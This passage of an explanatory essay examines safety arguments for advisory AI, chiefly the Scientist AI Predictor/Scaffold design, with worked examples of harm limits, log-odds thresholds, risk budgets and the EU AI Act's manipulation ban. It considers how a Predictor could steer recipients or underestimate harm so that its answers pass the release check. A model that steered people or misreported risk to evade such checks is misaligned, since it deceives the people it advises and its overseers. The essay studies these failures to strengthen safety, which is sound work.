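To repair the argument, a developer would have to replace step 3 with a limit on how far any available answer can shift the recipient's decision, and add a limit on how much is at stake in each decision. The original step 3 is also an odd thing for a developer to want to prove, since it bases the case for safety on the product being nearly useless.

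### What the designers of Scientist AI claim

Scientist AI is a proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a powerful system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous AI agent needs intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own. The Scientist AI design keeps the intelligence, reduces the means to act to reporting probabilities, and is meant to prevent goals from forming.

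They write that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting", but unlike the argument from limited value, their case doesn't depend on the answers being worth little. They expect Scientist AI to speed up research dramatically, including in healthcare, and they accept that a system which only answers questions still affects the world, because its users act on its answers.

A system that aimed for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A forecast of an election could change the result. If several forecasts would each come true once people read them, even a system that aimed only to be accurate would in effect be choosing which outcome occurs. People could also misuse an honest system, for example to write propaganda tailored to particular voters.

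The 2025 paper offers two main remedies for the effects of answers. Users can ask for a forecast of a world in which the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once, the idea behind the counterfactual Oracle. Developers can also have a separate copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer would do harm, and withhold it if so.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later turned these ideas into a formal argument. It divides the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, ordinary software that decides what to release. The paper argues that training gives the Predictor no reason to influence anyone, and it has the Scaffold withhold any answer that would raise the probability of a named harm too much. Neither the argument about training nor the rule for withholding answers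 uses the value of the information.

### Three claims that need three quantities

A developer might want to make any of three claims about an advisory AI, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Quantity it needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the AI is worthwhile | The benefit, compared with the recipient's next-best source | Trials in which someone later finds out which decision was right |
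| No answer can make a disaster much likelier | The largest rise in the disaster's probability that any available answer could cause | Restrictions on the answers, or on what recipients can do with them |
| The system is not steering people | Whether training or design selected answers for their effects | Inspection of the rewards, and tests that vary what the adviser stands to gain |

Evidence that an adviser is worth asking on average, has no reason to steer people, or can't cause a disaster does little to support the other two claims. Suppose a medical AI improves 999 of every 1,000 prescriptions but recommends a fatal dose in the other. Asking it might be worthwhile on average, even though some of its answers are disastrous for the patients who get them. A counterfactual Oracle has no reason to steer anyone, but its honest forecast could still start a run on a bank. An adviser that can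 only choose between two well-tested medicines can't cause a disaster, but it may steer every patient to the more expensive one.

The claim about disasters concerns only shifts towards the disaster. Limiting every shift is simpler, but the drawbacks outweigh that advantage.

### What it costs to limit every shift

Suppose a developer could guarantee that no answer shifts a recipient's decision by more than 0.02, and that the best and worst results of any decision differ by at most £5,000. The expected loss from one answer is then at most 0.02 × £5,000 = £100. A recipient who asks about twelve unrelated decisions a year can expect to lose at most £1,200.

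With a million recipients, the limit on losses is £1.2 billion a year. They make 12 million decisions between them, so a shift of 0.02 could spoil 240,000 of them at £5,000 each. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the advice is worth. The inequality limits gains as well as losses, so the AI can also benefit each recipient by at most £1,200 a year.

That may be far less than she needs. If she would choose wrongly in 30 per cent of her decisions without advice, and each mistake costs £5,000, her mistakes cost £18,000 a year on average. A perfect adviser could save her all of that, but an adviser within the limit can save her at most a fifteenth of it. The developer would have to allow a shift of 0.3 for an adviser to save the full £18,000, and an adviser with that much influence could also cost her £18,000 if her decisions left enough room for new mistakes.

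The adviser could easily stay within the limit by answering one question in 50, chosen at random, and not answering the rest. Compared with constant silence, the probability of any decision would then change by at most 0.02, even if the recipient always followed the advice. But this would lose 98 per cent of the benefit, which shows how little influence the limit allows.

Proving that a normal adviser obeys the limit would be much harder. If half the people in a trial would choose a given option without advice, the researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. The trial would cover only the answers they tested. In the largest trial of everyday advice, the difference in the share of people who reported following the advice was 16 percentage points.

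The word "unrelated" also matters. Suppose twelve answers each shift one step of a pension transfer by 0.02, whatever happened at the earlier steps. Together they could shift the whole sequence by up to 0.24. If the combined result can cost the recipient £500,000, the limit on her expected loss is £120,000, even though no single step appeared to have more than £5,000 at stake.

### Limiting only the rise in named harms

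The developer could instead name the outcomes that nobody wants and limit how much likelier an answer may make them, leaving all other shifts free. For a named harm *H*, the rule is

P(H if the answer is released) − P(H if it is withheld) ≤ limit

In the courtroom, let the harm be that a case ends with the conviction of an innocent person.

| Answer the judge gets | Shift in verdicts | Rise in the probability of the named harm | Benefit to the judge |
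|---|---|---|---|
| The full truth | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The prosecutor's optimal honest investigation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A believed lie that everyone is guilty | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

A limit of 0.02 on wrongful convictions allows the full truth, under which no innocent person is convicted, whereas a limit of 0.02 on the shift would forbid it. With the limit on wrongful convictions, the prosecutor can still slant his investigation, but only enough to convict two innocent defendants in 100 along with the 30 guilty ones. The judge's benefit is then 0.28, almost as much as the full truth would give her.

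The recipient with £5,000 decisions does just as well. If answers may raise the probability of the wrong choice by at most 0.02 in any state but may lower it by any amount, her expected loss is still at most £1,200 a year, while she could gain up to £18,000.

Bengio and colleagues use a rule of this type in the 2026 paper, though they measure the rise in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The Scaffold withholds an answer if

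log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The Predictor estimates both probabilities, so the system that wrote the answer also estimates how dangerous it is.

#### Very rare, very grave events

Log-odds are better suited than probabilities to rare disasters. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the AI says nothing. A rule that lets an answer raise the probability by as much as 0.02 would permit 200,000 additional expected deaths. A rule that instead limits the increase in natural log-odds to 0.2 would let an answer multiply the risk by at most about 1.22, which adds about two expected deaths.

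The designers still have to choose the details carefully. Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, to avoid infinite log-odds. If the floor were one in 100,000, an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 would count as no rise, though it would add 90 expected deaths.

No experiment could confirm that an answer had raised a one-in-a-million risk by less than a fifth. For the most serious harms, the rule is therefore no more reliable than the Predictor's own estimates.

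#### Naming the harm

Somebody has to write the list of harms, and the safety check will miss any outcome that nobody thought of. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harms to people and call it a very difficult question. They add that a definition of harm that a powerful system couldn't get around would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human wishes. They argue that their definition needn't be that good, because they use it only to decide which answers to release and never to train the Predictor. The Predictor therefore has no incentive to look for gaps in it.

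This seems right but incomplete, because gaps can matter even if nobody is looking for them. A list that includes wrongful convictions but leaves out public accusations would allow a report that caused an acquitted defendant to lose his job.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their analysis makes this assumption, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate threshold. Hudson's intensive-care example shows the trouble the assumption can cause. Forecasting a risk of death above 70 per cent brings extra care that cuts the risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent, so no forecast can be accurate.

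When no forecast would come true, the 2026 paper allows the Scaffold to release the one that misses by the least. Here that is 70 per cent, which misses by 20 points and brings no extra care. If giving no forecast would also bring no extra care, the forecast does not raise harm under the rule, so the Scaffold releases it and 90 per cent of the patients die. The design permits other criteria, so its developers could rank the possible forecasts by the number of deaths each would lead to, but only if they foresaw the problem.

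#### One recipient with great power

A limit on an answer's influence that is strict enough for household decisions can be far too loose for a finance minister's. If an answer can change the probability of a decision by 0.02, and £50 billion is at stake, the expected loss is up to £1 billion, almost as much as a million ordinary recipients could together lose in a year.

The same answer can also be harmless when given to one person and disastrous when given to another. A student who reads that a radar signal is probably a missile may do nothing, but an officer with the authority to fire back may not have time to check. The 2026 rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it, given the context the Scaffold supplies, such as the wording of the question and perhaps earlier questions. The rule can account for the officer's authority only if that context reveals who is asking or at least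 allows a guess.

#### Many recipients moved the same way

Expected losses add up the same way whether or not recipients make the same mistake, but the worst case is much worse when they do. If a million people make their mistakes independently, a shift of 0.02 costs them close to £100 million for each decision. If they all rely on one answer that has a 2 per cent chance of misleading everybody, they usually lose nothing but occasionally lose £5 billion at once. A loss on that scale might do further damage, such as bringing down a bank, which isn't counted in the £5,000 each person loses.

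Small increases in the probability of one shared harm can also accumulate. Suppose the rule allows each answer to raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01, which makes a rare disaster about 1 per cent more likely. If the increases add up, 1,000 answers could raise the log-odds by almost 10 and the probability from one in a million to about 2 per cent, though every answer complied with the rule.

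Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. They distinguish the threshold for one answer from a limit on everything the system releases, and say that developers must check or assume that the overall limit holds. They suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers. But a budget of 0.2 split evenly across a million answers would let each one add only 0.0000002 to the log-odds, which is probably far too little for any system to estimate. The paper also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. Two companies that each kept to their own budget could together exceed what either would allow.

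### Evidence that a system is not steering

The limits on named harms depend on the Predictor's honesty, so much of the 2026 paper is about why training shouldn't produce a Predictor that underestimates harm to get its answers released. Training scores the Predictor by how closely its probabilities match those that a fixed body of evidence supports. What people do after reading its answers never affects its score, and developers may not choose between versions of the model by the effects they had. Developers may add records of those effects to the evidence only for a new round of training, where the records are facts to explain like any others.

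This rules out direct selection for effect, but a dangerous Predictor might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any point in training,

chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by their training score and define *R* as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but showing that both numbers are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. A search for dangerous Predictors could show that *R* is larger than a developer thought, but finding none doesn't prove that *R* is small.

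They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to severely damage 100 healthy users, the Predictor would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

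The errors needn't be independent. One mistaken belief, for example that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000. If 1 per cent of Predictors held that belief, the share of dangerous ones could be close to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But they define danger by the probabilities that the evidence supports, so a Predictor with a mistaken belief doesn't count as dangerous if the evidence supports that belief. They leave open whether the evidence is good enough.

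Their formal condition for a Predictor with no stake in the outcome also rules out only some kinds of steering. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and a published forecast affects which way it goes. A Predictor that meets the condition has to treat mirror-image futures alike. It can't push the number towards 5 from both above and below, because the mirror image of that policy would push it towards −5. But it can push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

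The Scaffold does choose answers for their effects. Suppose that a forecast that a bank will survive and a forecast that it will collapse would each come true if depositors read it. The 2026 paper allows the Scaffold to release the less harmful forecast, as long as the designers state the criterion openly and somebody audits it. Most people would want this, but it is still steering. The claim that nothing selects answers for their effects can therefore apply to the Predictor but not to the whole system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the release rule intentionally sensitive to consequences.

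*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of an arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls. That makes sense for an advisory system, where a second party could check the Predictor's estimates of harm without relying on the same model.

### A legal test that combines the measures

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act uses several of these ideas together. The text that the EU adopted in 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold:

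- The technique has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The condition about informed decisions resembles the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The condition that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made concerns a shift in particular people's decisions. The condition about harm concerns a loss of benefit, including to third parties. Because either the aim or the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove the system's aim.

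Suppose an AI took the prosecutor's place. A lie that the judge believes would meet all the ban's conditions, since it deceives her, changes her verdicts and sends innocent people to prison. The slanted but honest investigation would probably fall outside the ban. It changes 60 verdicts and seriously harms 30 innocent people, but the judge knows how the investigation works and can still make an informed decision. A lie told only about guilty defendants would probably fall outside the ban too, because convicting them is hardly the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

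It would often be hard to prove that one person would have decided differently without the AI's influence. As the trials showed, comparing the average behaviour of two groups gives only a range for the probability that any one person's decision was changed. The Act also covers distorting a group's behaviour. That may be easier to prove, because a randomised trial can estimate how many more people in a group made a given choice.

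The requirement of significant harm may leave out small losses to many people. An AI that cost each of a million people £1,200 a year would do £1.2 billion of damage a year, but a court might not find any one person's loss significant. Akbulut and colleagues counted smaller harms in their experiments because, they argue, low-level harm to individuals can add up to large-scale harm to society. They note that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI under the Act also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

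Article 5(1)(a) bans a kind of conduct but doesn't limit how much an adviser could change. An honest AI complies with it even if its accurate warning could cause a bank run. To claim that no answer could make a disaster much more likely, the developer would still have to limit what the AI may say or what recipients can do based on its answers alone.
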